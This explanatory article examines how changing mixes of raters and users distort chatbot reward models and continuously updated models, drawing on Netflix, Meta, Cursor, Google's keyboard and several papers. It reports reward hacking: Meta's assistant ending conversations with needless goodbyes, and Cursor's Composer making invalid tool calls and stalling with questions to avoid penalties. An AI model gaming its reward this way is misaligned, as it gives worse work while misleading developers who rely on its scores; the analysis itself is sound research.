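A company can change the feedback it gets by changing how it asks. The Alexa Prize platform asked users at the end of a conversation to rate, from 1 to 5, how they felt about speaking with the chatbot again. *Sounding Board* reports that users rated 43% of conversations lasting at least three turns. Users of Meta's assistant, who were not asked, put a heart on about one message in a thousand. The first figure is per conversation and the second is per message, but the gap is so large that the way of asking probably accounts for much of it.

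Suppose the developer in the noon example starts asking everyone directly, and 40% of both work users and leisure users now answer. B's win rate falls from 53% back to 46%. On a chart, it would look as if users suddenly liked warm responses less, although the new figure is more accurate.

Asking users directly doesn't guarantee a representative sample. GitHub emailed its productivity survey to 17,420 Copilot users, and Ziegler and colleagues matched 2,047 responses to usage records, about 12% of the people contacted. These respondents had accepted slightly more of Copilot's suggestions than users as a whole. People who get more out of a product may be more likely to answer a survey about it.

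People who keep rating sometimes start to use the scale differently. Koren found that the average Netflix rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to more than 3.6 in early 2004. Each average he plotted covers 100,000 ratings, so chance can't explain the jump. A change in the product is a more likely cause than hundreds of thousands of people suddenly enjoying films more. New wording beside the stars could have made people rate more generously, or better recommendations could have led them to films they liked more.

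These two causes would call for opposite responses. If new wording caused the jump, a 3.6 from 2005 means roughly what a 3.4 meant in 2003, and the service is no better. If better recommendations caused it, customers were happier with what they watched. Comparing similar customers' ratings of the same films before and after the jump could help separate the two causes, because new wording should raise ratings even for films customers would have chosen anyway. A chatbot company that moves or renames its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, or adds a pop-up, faces the same problem, and it will find the cause more easily if it has kept a dated record of such changes.

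People can change how they use a rating scale even when the scale itself stays the same. Koren gives the example of a customer who once gave three stars to a film that was neither good nor bad and now gives three stars to a disappointing one. If many people drift in this direction, average scores rise while satisfaction stays the same, which is called rating inflation. Customers who rate workers in a marketplace have a particular reason to inflate scores, because a low score may keep a worker from getting their next job. Chatbot users have less reason to do this, and their expectations may well rise as they try better models, which would lower scores.

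Asking users to choose between two responses avoids much of this problem. If a user becomes more generous, both responses benefit equally and the choice stays the same. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating can shift, because the user judges the response against a private standard that may change. But both kinds of feedback are equally vulnerable to a change in who answers.

An apparent change in one person's taste may also come from several people with stable tastes sharing an account. Koren notes that members of a household often share a Netflix account, and that ratings made close together in time are more likely to come from the same person. Families and small offices may also share chatbot accounts. If the ratings from one account favor terse answers in the morning and playful ones after school, they may come from a parent and a child.

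Ratings can also change as a product gets older, because its audience changes. In the Netflix data, films received higher ratings the longer they had been in the catalogue, possibly because many people try a new release out of curiosity, while those who pick a film several years later are more likely to know that they will enjoy it. A book's average rating may instead fall over time if its first buyers are the author's fans and other readers arrive later.

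Either pattern could appear when a company releases a new model and keeps the old one available. Enthusiasts may try the new model first and rate it more generously than later users will, or more harshly if they test it on harder problems. People who still choose the old model probably like it, so its approval rate may rise after most of its users have left.

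## What a reward model learns from a changing mix of raters

A reward model usually has no information about who rated a response or when. If work users and leisure users send the same request and like different answers, the model must still give each answer a single score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's ratings but is missing from the model's input. Its examples include the rater's identity, the day of the week and the month.

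### From a win rate to a trained policy

When several groups' choices go into one log, the scores with the lowest total penalty are those that match the log's overall win rate. In the noon-and-evening example, the warm response B won 46% of comparisons at noon and 61% in the evening. Turning the Bradley–Terry formula around gives the gap between the two scores, with p as B's win rate:

$$r_B-r_A=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

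The gap is −0.16 for the noon log and +0.45 for the evening log. Work users' choices alone would give −0.41 and leisure users' choices alone +0.85, so neither log's scores describe either group.

Training then turns this gap into behaviour. If the policy starts out equally likely to write A and B, the earlier formula for the best attainable policy becomes

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(B)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(A)}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

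When the penalty strength β is 1, the policy writes B exactly as often as raters chose it. When β is 0.1, the formula raises the odds to the tenth power, so odds of 46 to 54 become about 1 to 5, and odds of 61 to 39 become about 88 to 1. The policy trained on the noon log therefore writes B 17% of the time and the one trained on the evening log writes it 99% of the time, a difference of 82 percentage points, while the win rates in the two logs differ by 15.

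| Leisure users' share of raters | B's win rate | Reward gap | Policy writes B (β = 0.5) | Policy writes B (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (noon) | 46% | −0.16 | 42% | 17% |
| 33% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 52% | +0.08 | 54% | 69% |
| 50% | 55% | +0.20 | 60% | 88% |
| 70% (evening) | 61% | +0.45 | 71% | 99% |

The policy is most sensitive to the mix when raters are almost evenly split. Anthropic's figures for personal use of Claude, combined with the invented preferences, gave B a win rate of 50.5% on weekdays and about 55% at weekends. With β at 0.1, a policy would write B 55% of the time if trained on the weekday log and about 88% if trained on the weekend log.

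Optimisation enlarges chance differences too. If a log has 1,000 comparisons between two equally popular responses, one response will quite often win 52% of them by luck, and the policy would then produce that response 69% of the time. A larger log reduces this error.

The trained policy is worse for users who are missing from the log. A policy trained on the noon log and used in the evening would have a 43% chance of writing the response that a randomly chosen evening user prefers, compared with 61% for a policy trained on the evening log. All these figures are for the optimum, which real training may not reach.

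### Ranking more than two responses

With only two responses, the reward model gives the higher score to whichever one won more comparisons. With more than two, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard training ranks them by a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda count is its average win rate against the other responses:

$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b)$$

Here n is the number of responses, and p(a,b) is the share of raters, with all groups pooled, who choose a over b. Training adjusts each response's score until its predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If every pair comes up equally often, a response with more wins must therefore end up with a higher score.

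Suppose the model can also write C, an even chattier version of the warm response. Work users like A best, then B, then C. Leisure users like B best, then C, then A. Each rater always chooses according to their own ranking, and work users make up 60% of the raters.

| Response | Win rate against A | Win rate against B | Win rate against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (terse) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
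| B (warm) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C (chatty) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model scores B highest, although 60% of the raters prefer A to both alternatives. B scores higher than A because all raters prefer B to C, while leisure users rank A last. A would score highest only if work users made up more than two-thirds of the raters. Without C, more than half would be enough.

The winner therefore depends on who is rating and on which responses the developer compares. If a new version of the model started writing chatty responses like C, the order of A's and B's scores could reverse, even with the same raters and tastes.

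The theorem assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give any response any score, and an equal chance of comparing every pair. Deployment logs don't meet the last condition, because users see only the responses that current versions of the model write. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied how much average satisfaction this kind of training can lose. They describe the fitted scores as the preferences of a "mythical user" who best explains everyone's choices. When the policy must also stay close to its starting point, and the two responses in a pair aren't chosen independently, they found no upper limit on the worst-case loss. This result gives little information about the usual loss.

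### Strong preferences count for little

A comparison records which response someone preferred, but not how much the choice mattered to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. It asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. If 80% of the users come from high-income families, most of the feedback will favour leaving the information out.

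Suppose the information is worth 10 points to each low-income student and -1 point to everyone else, who find it mildly annoying. Including it benefits users by 1.2 points on average, but the response that includes it loses the comparison 80% to 20%. If low-income students became a majority of the raters, the reward model would reverse its ranking, although the information would be worth the same to each of these students as before.

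*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) analyses a similar case, in which 70% of users slightly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer the other. Standard training favours the majority's option however much the minority dislikes it. A user who feels strongly will choose the same way nearly every time, but each choice counts only once.

A proposed alternative training rule recovers the population's average ranking if individual tastes are spread symmetrically around the average. In simulations with artificial users modelled on real people, standard training disagreed with the population's average preference in 12% of comparisons, and the new rule disagreed in 8%. The rule gives a better average of the people who supplied the ratings, but it can't recover the opinions of the evening users if they are missing from the log.

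### Experiments that change the mix

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested what happens when training data combine two standards. Annotators of a public Anthropic dataset had chosen the more helpful response in one half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both. Then they showed all three models jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, each with a safe response and a harmful one.

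| Training data | Harmful response scored higher | More helpful response identified on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Both kinds | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Harmlessness comparisons only | 3.7% | 49.5% |

The mix of comparisons strongly affected which responses the reward model favoured. Here the annotators' instructions differed, and the change between datasets was much larger than a normal weekly swing in users. But the mechanism would be the same if a product's users changed from people who mostly want help to people who mostly worry about harm.

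The researchers also built reward models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. In one version, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. A low figure can be a sign to developers that something missing from the input is affecting the ratings, but it doesn't show whether that is the annotators' instructions, their tastes, the day of the week or something else.

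In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied the raters instead. They paid 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts related to gender. Everyone rated responses from the same collection, so different groups' interests couldn't affect the choice of topics. The researchers then trained separate versions of seven language models on different groups' ratings, using the same number of ratings from each group in a comparison.

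Models trained on liberals' ratings did 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. The difference between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was 4.7 points on the same measure. Models trained on women's ratings did 3.4 points better on toxicity than models trained on men's ratings.

These differences came from replacing one group entirely with another. A product whose mix of raters shifts by 15 percentage points would probably see a smaller effect, though strong optimisation could enlarge it. People within each group also disagreed a great deal, so a developer could predict fairly little about a rater's taste in responses from their sex, ethnicity and politics alone.

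### When a changed mix does no harm

If every group prefers the same response, no mix of those groups can reverse the overall preference. Suppose work users preferred B in 60% of comparisons and leisure users in 70%. B's overall win rate would stay between 60% and 70%, and with β at 0.1 the policy would write B at least 98% of the time. Users probably agree this way about many plain failures, such as code that doesn't run.

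A changed mix can also be harmless when the groups disagree, as long as the prompt makes clear which group is asking. If work users ask for contract checks and leisure users ask for bedtime stories, the reward model can favour terse responses for contract checks and warm responses for stories. An evening log will contain more story requests, but the best style for each kind of request stays the same.

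Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the inputs become more or less common while the right answer for each input stays the same. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) reviews earlier results on the problem. If a model is flexible enough to represent the true relation between inputs and answers, ordinary training needs no correction for the shift. If it isn't, training will favor accuracy on the most common inputs. Even a flexible model needs some examples of each kind, so it would still learn little about bedtime stories from a log with hardly any of them.

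The noon-and-evening example doesn't meet this condition, because both groups send the same prompt. In practice, earlier turns in a conversation may show whether someone is at work or chatting for company, and Meta's heart model takes up to ten of them as input. But a short first message often reveals very little.

Clues in the prompt can also stop being reliable. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that users often write the prompts whose responses they rate, so the same trait can affect both the question and the rating. In their example, a medical expert asks about niche topics and also likes detailed answers full of jargon. A reward model trained on such ratings could learn to link the preference for jargon to niche medical questions rather than to the experts who ask them.

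This does no harm while only experts ask those questions. But if a medical chatbot starts with doctors and later attracts patients, the patients may ask about the same rare drug interaction and get an answer they can't follow.

Some useful comparisons may also be missing from the log. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that models tend to answer professional questions in a formal tone. If users never see an informal answer to a professional question, their ratings can't show whether they would like one, no matter how many users ask such questions.

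Some kinds of request get a higher ratio of positive to negative reactions than others. Nie and colleagues found that a reward model trained on feedback on single responses could use this difference to score responses by recognising the kind of request and ignoring the quality of the response. When training compares several responses to one prompt, a bonus for the topic applies to all of them and cancels out. It doesn't cancel out when the developer compares scores across prompts, for example by keeping only training examples that score above a threshold. A change in the mix of requests could then change which topics the next model is trained on most.

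Even scores that come from annotators' comparisons can mislead when used to compare different prompts. Nie and colleagues selected prompts with low average scores to try to find those the model handled badly. This selected four times too many role-play and romance prompts, because long conversations tended to score lower whatever their quality.

### Meta's hearts and needless goodbyes

Meta's reward model trained on heart emoji is the best-documented one that uses live users' reactions. Han and colleagues found that these reactions, left on about 0.1% of messages, clustered in conversations where users bonded with the AI, asked for recommendations or worked on personal writing. Users often left hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation.

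The team trained the reward model on a million examples, chosen so that 10% had hearts. The scores are still useful for ranking responses, but this mix makes them overstate how often people react. The ordinary model's responses scored 2.2% on average, more than 20 times the real rate of hearts.

The team then tested the reward model on 5,000 conversations from after the training period. When comparing a response that had a heart with one that didn't, it scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. The team chose this measure partly because it doesn't depend on the proportion of hearts, which they say often changes in user feedback. Some of the reward model's accuracy may come from recognising the kinds of conversation that attract hearts. The team found it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and considered it useful mainly for tone and style.

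In another test, the reward model scored ten versions of the assistant on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts that Meta measured in live A/B tests. This is strong evidence that the reward model could predict which version would receive hearts more often, but weaker evidence that its predictions would hold for a different audience, because the versions in an A/B test have similar audiences. The test also didn't include any versions trained directly to earn hearts.

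When Meta trained the assistant to earn hearts, the results were mixed. Meta weighted the heart score at 0.1 in one version and 0.3 in another, and kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 in both.

| Weight on the heart score | Change in live rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
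| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Both increases in hearts were statistically significant, though the smaller one only narrowly. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Responses became more cheerful, and both retrained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The version with the highest weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and it kept saying goodbye when one user typed gibberish.

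In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. Goodbyes often came at the end of conversations that users had enjoyed, but saying goodbye early doesn't make a conversation enjoyable. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises its score by exploiting a pattern like this one, which is in the reward model but doesn't reflect what the developer wanted.

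The experiment shows how a pattern from a tiny and unusual part of the log can change responses elsewhere, but it doesn't measure the effect of a changing audience, because Meta didn't vary who was leaving the hearts. If more people used the assistant for companionship over a holiday, those users would probably leave a larger share of the hearts, and a model trained on that period might become even more effusive with everyone.

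Nie and colleagues found similar problems with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on Meta's AI characters. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when compliments and good wishes were common. They also tended to rate only the model's final answer and not its clarifying questions, so the reward model favoured long answers over useful questions. After these findings and the failure of one release, version 12, the team used such signals to help select training examples but not as direct rewards in reinforcement learning.

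### How one reward model fared on later data

The main reward model for Meta's AI characters learned from trained annotators who compared pairs of responses. Nie and colleagues tested four versions of it on four batches of comparisons from late 2024. Each version was named after a batch and had trained on that batch and all earlier ones.

| Reward model | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
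|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The table shows how often each reward model agreed with the annotators. In batches where annotators judged the last response in an existing conversation, the September model's agreement fell from 72.5% on its own batch to between 56% and 58% on the next three. In batches where annotators chatted with the characters themselves, it fell from 61% to between 50% and 51%, no better than the 50% that guessing would give.

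Trained annotators rather than users gave the labels, under largely constant guidelines, so a change in which users leave ratings can't explain these drops. The conversations Meta sampled and the responses annotators compared could have changed. Some of the questions annotators answered did change, as Meta added features and noticed new faults.

Changes in the responses alone might account for much of the drop. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a reward model learns from an early policy's responses, then scores responses from a policy that moves further from the early one during training. Its estimates can become unreliable even if the raters and their tastes stay the same. Retraining the reward model as the policy changed, with more weight on examples that resembled the new policy's responses, improved results on summarisation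 and chatbot tasks.

In Meta's table, the September model's accuracy fell at once and then stayed roughly level, since it did about as well on the December batch as on the October one. That doesn't look like slow, steady drift. Each batch may have had its own mix of topics and response styles. A reward model may also score better on its own batch simply because it was trained on similar examples.

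The batches don't seem to have contradicted one another either. Adding the October comparisons lowered accuracy on the September batch by only one point, and the December model did well on all four batches. If the annotators had reversed their preferences for similar responses, fitting the new batch should have made the model worse on the old one. So the shift seems more like the change from contracts to bedtime stories than the noon-and-evening conflict, where one prompt needs two different answers. It still mattered to the developer, because the September model was unreliable on new conversations until it was trained on examples of them.

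Disagreement among annotators also limits what these percentages can show. In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair. A reward model not trained on those pairs matched a randomly chosen annotator 59% of the time, and training barely improved that figure. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, training raised accuracy from about 67% to 71%. A developer who tests a reward model against single, noisy judgements could miss a real improvement, and presumably a real decline.

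### What more users can add

A log with many ratings may still come from only a few people. *WildReward* tested whether the number of users matters by training reward models on pairs of WildChat feedback datasets. The datasets in each pair were the same size, but one had ten times as many users as the other. At every size tested, the reward model trained on feedback from more users did better on a benchmark for picking the better of two responses.

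A heavy user's ratings partly repeat the same tastes and habits, so replacing some with other people's ratings should help a reward model generalise. But the benchmark has its own answer key, so a better score on it doesn't mean the reward model represents any particular target population more accurately.

A small amount of feedback can have a large effect when it concerns one kind of request. *WildReward* corrected the labels in about 572 cases where users had complained about a proper refusal, about 0.3% of the 186,000 training examples. The smaller of its two reward models preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer in 90.4% of test cases with the correction and 28.5% without it.

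The correction also made the reward model more likely to favour refusing harmless requests. It preferred a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal in 72.0% of cases, down from 97.0%. An influx of users who often test a chatbot's limits could therefore greatly change how a reward model scores refusals, even if their complaints were too few to change the overall approval rate.

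## What happens when a model is updated continuously

A developer who trains a reward model on months of feedback can choose which months to include, but one who retrains every few hours has much less choice because each update has to use the feedback that has just arrived.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor retrains Composer, its coding model, on the reactions of programmers at work. Jackson and colleagues described the method in March 2026. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from sessions with the current version. Cursor converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights and tests the new version. If the tests show no significant loss of quality, the new version replaces the old one. Reactions arrive within an hour of a suggested edit, and the whole cycle takes about five hours.

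Cursor works this fast to keep its data on-policy, or nearly so. Even with fresh data, the rewards are noisy and training needs large batches to make progress. Jackson and colleagues expect that older data would make progress harder and make training more likely to reinforce a behavior past the point where it helps.

Tab, Cursor's model for predicting a programmer's next edit, has an even shorter cycle. In 2025, Jackson and colleagues reported that it handled more than 400 million requests a day and that Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step. They illustrate the reward with a simple scheme that gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is p − 0.25, so the model should show it only if p is at least 25%.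 The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion.

Both loops seem to have improved the product. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the rate at which its edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. (Cursor has since moved on to Composer 2.5, which the DeepLearning.AI article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes.) The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total, so most of the gain came from not making suggestions they would have rejected.

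Composer also learned two ways to raise its reward without writing better code. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

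In both cases, the model changed which of its actions received a score. This resembles a response-rate shift, except that the policy caused it while users behaved the same. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to pull off with real users than in a simulated test, and that each one works like a bug report. But they caught the second trick by monitoring how often Composer edited code. A trick that didn't affect any metric Cursor was monitoring could have lasted longer.

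### Each update covers part of a day

A five-hour batch of feedback can't cover a full day of use. In winter, a batch collected between 9 a.m. and 2 p.m. Greenwich time comes from London's working day and Delhi's afternoon and early evening, while most of California is asleep. A batch collected between 7 p.m. and midnight covers the middle of California's working day and the hours after midnight in Delhi. Cursor has not reported that the time of day affects its models, so this possibility is inferred from how the loop works.

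Under the simple Tab reward, a small difference between weekday and weekend users could change which suggestions the model learns to show. On GitHub Copilot, weekend programmers accepted slightly more suggestions than weekday programmers. Suppose weekday programmers would accept a certain kind of suggestion 23% of the time and weekend programmers 27% of the time. Showing it would earn an average reward of −0.02 on weekdays and +0.02 on weekends. Weekday updates would therefore train the model to withhold such suggestions, and weekend updates would train it to show them.

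How far the model swings depends on the size of each update. Take the noon-and-evening example again, with two updates a day and β at 0.1. Suppose each update moves the policy a fixed fraction of the way towards the best policy for the latest log, measured by the logarithm of the odds of writing the warm response B. After several days, the policy settles into a daily cycle:

| Distance each update moves the policy | Policy writes B after the noon update | Policy writes B after the evening update |
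|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the way | 78% | 83% |
| Half of the way | 60% | 92% |
| All the way | 17% | 99% |

Small updates keep the policy close to what it would learn from the pooled log, while large ones make it follow the latest users' preferences with a delay. For example, evening users get the version trained on noon feedback. With full-size updates, they would get the warm response 17% of the time, although they prefer it in 61% of comparisons. The next day's noon users, who lean towards the terse response, would get the warm one 99% of the time.

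Cursor is probably closer to the top row. Its noisy rewards and modest gains suggest that one batch doesn't change Composer much. Programmers in different time zones may also agree about most code, and a model can often infer from the surrounding files what kind of work someone is doing. A chatbot trained the same way on tone or length would be at greater risk from its update schedule.

Training on recent users can also be useful. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or kinds of work, and they point out that live training suits this because the feedback comes from the people who work there or do that work.

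### Mistakes that build up overnight

Repeated updates can also turn small errors in interpreting feedback into large ones. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied small language models that worked on 30 tasks a day for simulated users and trained every night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. The study covered 127 runs, some lasting a simulated year.

In a simulated online shop, one version used a separate model to judge from each user's reaction whether an attempt had succeeded. This judge sometimes mistook polite resignation, such as "thanks for trying", for success. Three of the version's five runs collapsed after the model trained on these mislabeled failures on the first night. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to a model trained on the true outcomes, but then they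 slowly declined, with lessons that were still accurate but few.

In a second test, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the model had completed their request. The judging model read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures that the customers had thanked the model for. Across 97 of the two-week shopping runs, those with a higher share of failures among their training examples tended to have worse final results (rank correlation −0.81).

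Kongsilp's users were simulated, their mix didn't change, and the models were far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots. The results still suggest how a change in users could harm a model that is updated continuously. If a holiday brought in users who thank the model whatever it does, more of its failures would enter training, and the next version would build on what the model had learned from them. Yearly retraining would mix that week's feedback with the rest of the year's.

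### Learning from day and night in turn

In *Semi-Cyclic Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Eichner, Koren and colleagues (2019) study a simpler version of the problem, in which a model learns from day users, then night users, then day users again. They divide training into cycles, such as 24-hour days, and each cycle into blocks, such as day and night. Each block has its own kind of example, and the blocks always come in the same order. Training for K cycles, with m blocks per cycle and n examples per block, uses T = Kmn examples.

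The training method is stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights slightly after each example to reduce its error. Its usual guarantee assumes that the examples arrive in random order. Under that assumption, the excess error (the gap between the trained model's average error and that of the best single model) shrinks at least as fast as B/√T, up to a constant. Here T is the number of examples, and B is a limit on the size of the model's weights, unrelated to response B.

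When the blocks take turns, Eichner and colleagues proved that the worst case is much less favourable. For some problems, no method that learns from one example at a time in this order can get the excess error below about B/K. Comparing the two rates gives

$$\frac{B/K}{B/\sqrt{T}}=\frac{\sqrt{Kmn}}{K}=\sqrt{\frac{mn}{K}}$$

B/K depends on the number of days, not the number of examples per day, so collecting ten times as many examples each day doesn't improve the worst case.

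The proof uses a problem in which the model has to discover a long chain of facts in order. Daytime examples reveal every other fact, and night-time examples reveal the ones between. Once the model has learned the next daytime fact, it can't learn another until night, so it learns at most two facts a day, however much data it gets. If the examples came in random order, it could learn the chain much faster.

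Eichner and colleagues take a realistic scale from Google's phone keyboard, whose models trained for about 300,000 steps a day over four or five days. The factor is √(300,000/5) = √60,000, or about 245, for five days and about 274 for four. These figures are rough because the keyboard's actual training method was somewhat different.

They also leave out constant factors. The proof gives a lower bound of B/(96K), and the usual guarantee is about 1.4B/√T. Including both constants reduces the gap in the five-day example from 245 to about 1.8. The true worst case could be larger than the proof shows, and the gap still grows without limit as the days get busier, but 245 is not an estimate of how much worse the keyboard's models were.

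### A separate average for each block

Eichner and colleagues offer a simple remedy. The developer trains one model through day and night as before, saving its weights along the way. At the end, the developer averages the weights from all the daytime blocks to make a day model and those from all the night blocks to make a night model. Each model serves the users of its own block.

The two models together are guaranteed to do about as well, on average, as the best single model would after training on the same examples in random order. The guarantee holds for any number of blocks, so a developer could have a model for every hour. It rests on an older result that the errors a model makes during this kind of training add up to little more than those of the best fixed model, whatever order the examples come in. Because of this, averaging within a block produces a good model for that block.

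Training a separate model from scratch on each block's data would also avoid the conflict, but each model would learn from only a fraction of the examples. With six blocks, the developer would need about six times as much data for the same guarantee.

The researchers tested the remedy on 1.6 million tweets, which a small model had to classify as positive or negative. They divided the tweets into ten simulated days of six four-hour blocks each. To make the blocks differ more, they deleted tweets until two-thirds were positive around midnight and one-third around noon. A single model trained on the blocks in order quickly adapted to the current block's balance and did worse on the others. Classifying each block's tweets with the latest version of the model from that block consistently worked better, and did as well as or better than a single model trained on shuffled tweets.

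In this experiment, time of day helped predict the right answer. It would also help a chatbot if night users wanted a different tone. But a separate model for night use would learn only from the people who rate at night, so a lawyer working late might get answers suited to people chatting in bed.

The remedy is also hard to combine with on-policy training. If users talk to an averaged night model, they are reacting to that model, not to the version the developer is about to update. Cursor's method would then have the old-data problem that its five-hour cycle was meant to avoid.

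### How much cycling hurts in experiments

Simulations suggest milder effects than the worst case, at least with few blocks. *Demystifying the Effects of Non-Independence in Federated Learning* (Arnold and Yesilbas, 2021) studies federated learning, in which a model is trained on users' own devices and only changes to the model go to a central server. In its simulations, a model learned to recognise handwritten digits from 100 simulated devices. Each block had different digits, so with two blocks, one might have 0 to 4 and the other 5 to 9.

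| Devices available for training | Average accuracy after 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| All devices in every round | 98.8% |
| Two blocks in turn | 95.5% |
| Five blocks in turn | 70.2% |

Using two blocks lowered accuracy by about three percentage points. With five, the model tended to forget earlier digits and mistake them for those in the last block, and the reported loss was up to 26%. Making some blocks much larger than others lowered accuracy further. Doubling the number of rounds raised five-block accuracy to 88.8% when the blocks were of equal size, and combining the devices' updates more often raised it to 93.9%.

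These blocks differ far more than a chatbot's day and night users, who ask for many of the same things. But the test was easier than real life in another respect, because the blocks changed after every round. The model went through 50 cycles with two blocks and 20 with five, while the keyboard models went through only four or five days. The good result for two blocks therefore shows that a model can cope with frequent alternation, but it is weaker evidence that a model can cope with a few long days.

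Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Convergence of Federated Averaging with Cyclic Client Participation* that cycling through groups of devices can even lead to faster learning than picking devices at random. This can happen, for example, when the devices within each group have similar data. It can also happen when every device in a group takes part in its turn, because no device is then left out for long, whereas random selection may pick some devices repeatedly and miss others. In tests on pictures of clothing, cycling raised accuracy by roughly 5–10% when the devices' data differed a lot. With the largest number of groups, accuracy also fluctuated during training under two of the three methods tested.

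Cho and colleagues' finding of faster learning is consistent with Eichner and colleagues' worst case, which has a handful of cycles with a huge number of steps in each block. Cho and colleagues' proof needs many cycles, and in their tests the groups changed after every round. A developer who retrains every five hours for a year goes through 365 daily cycles, which is much better than five cycles, provided that each batch changes the model only a little.

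Real audiences also change more gradually than a division into blocks implies. *Diurnal or Nocturnal?* models the shift as a changing blend of daytime and night-time users and finds that this matches observations from working systems better. Its method gives the two kinds of user slightly different branches of one model and uses the time of day to help tell them apart. This improved results on image recognition and next-word prediction.

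*Distributed Optimization over Block-Cyclic Data* (Ding, Niu and colleagues, 2020) extends the separate averages to many devices training at once. One of its methods also trains a separate model for each block and uses whichever does better at the time. On a standard set of small photographs, its algorithms were about 6% more accurate than ordinary federated training. No experiment in this group used a chatbot or people's ratings.

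### Google's keyboard in 2018

*Applied Federated Learning* (Yang, Andrew and colleagues, 2018) gives the best account of a day-and-night cycle in a real product. It describes a feature of Google's keyboard that suggested web searches as people typed. The team trained a small model to predict whether a user would click on a suggestion, so that the keyboard could hide the ones the user was unlikely to click.

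Phones took part in training only when they were charging, idle and on a connection such as Wi-Fi, which was mostly at night. Each round needed about 100 phones, and at least 80% of them had to report back within two minutes. Training therefore moved quickly around midnight Pacific time and almost stopped around noon.

Each phone stored its owner's clicks as they happened and used them for training later, when it was plugged in, so training at night wasn't limited to what people typed at night. The difference between night and day was whose phones were available.

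The researchers had restricted training to phones set to American or Canadian English, expecting their users to be in those countries. But many phones in India came with American English as the default. It is evening there when it is morning in California, so many of the phones training during the American day were in and around India. Phones charging in the daytime may also have been older ones with weak batteries. Google fixed the language problem in a later version of the system.

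The model's evaluation error was highest during the American day, when few phones were available and their owners were unlike the main population. The evaluation ran on whichever phones were available, so the error could have risen because the model was being tested on different people, even if the model itself hadn't changed. Daytime training may also have shifted the model towards those people, and the published curves don't separate the two effects.

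Google then released the model to users with the same language settings. The researchers compared the expected rise in the click rate with the actual one at two settings of the filter:

| Filter | Expected rise in click rate | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 17.4% | 14.5% |
| Strict | 42.2% | 34.0% |

The release produced about four-fifths of the expected gain. The filter also hid more than expected. At the moderate setting, it kept 77% of the clicks that users would have made without it, compared with the 89% the researchers had expected.

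Yang and colleagues offer several hypotheses for the shortfall. Training favoured people with reliable power and Wi-Fi, and phones that responded quickly. It excluded phones with less than two gigabytes of memory, which the release included. Users' behaviour might also have changed between training and release. The study didn't test these explanations separately, so it can't show how much of the shortfall came from the daily cycle.

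Chatbots run on company servers and don't have to wait for a phone to charge, so they wouldn't repeat this exact pattern. But Google knew every phone's language setting and still trained on people it hadn't meant to include. A chatbot developer could make a similar mistake by treating an account's language or time zone as a reliable sign of who is using it.

### When badly served users leave

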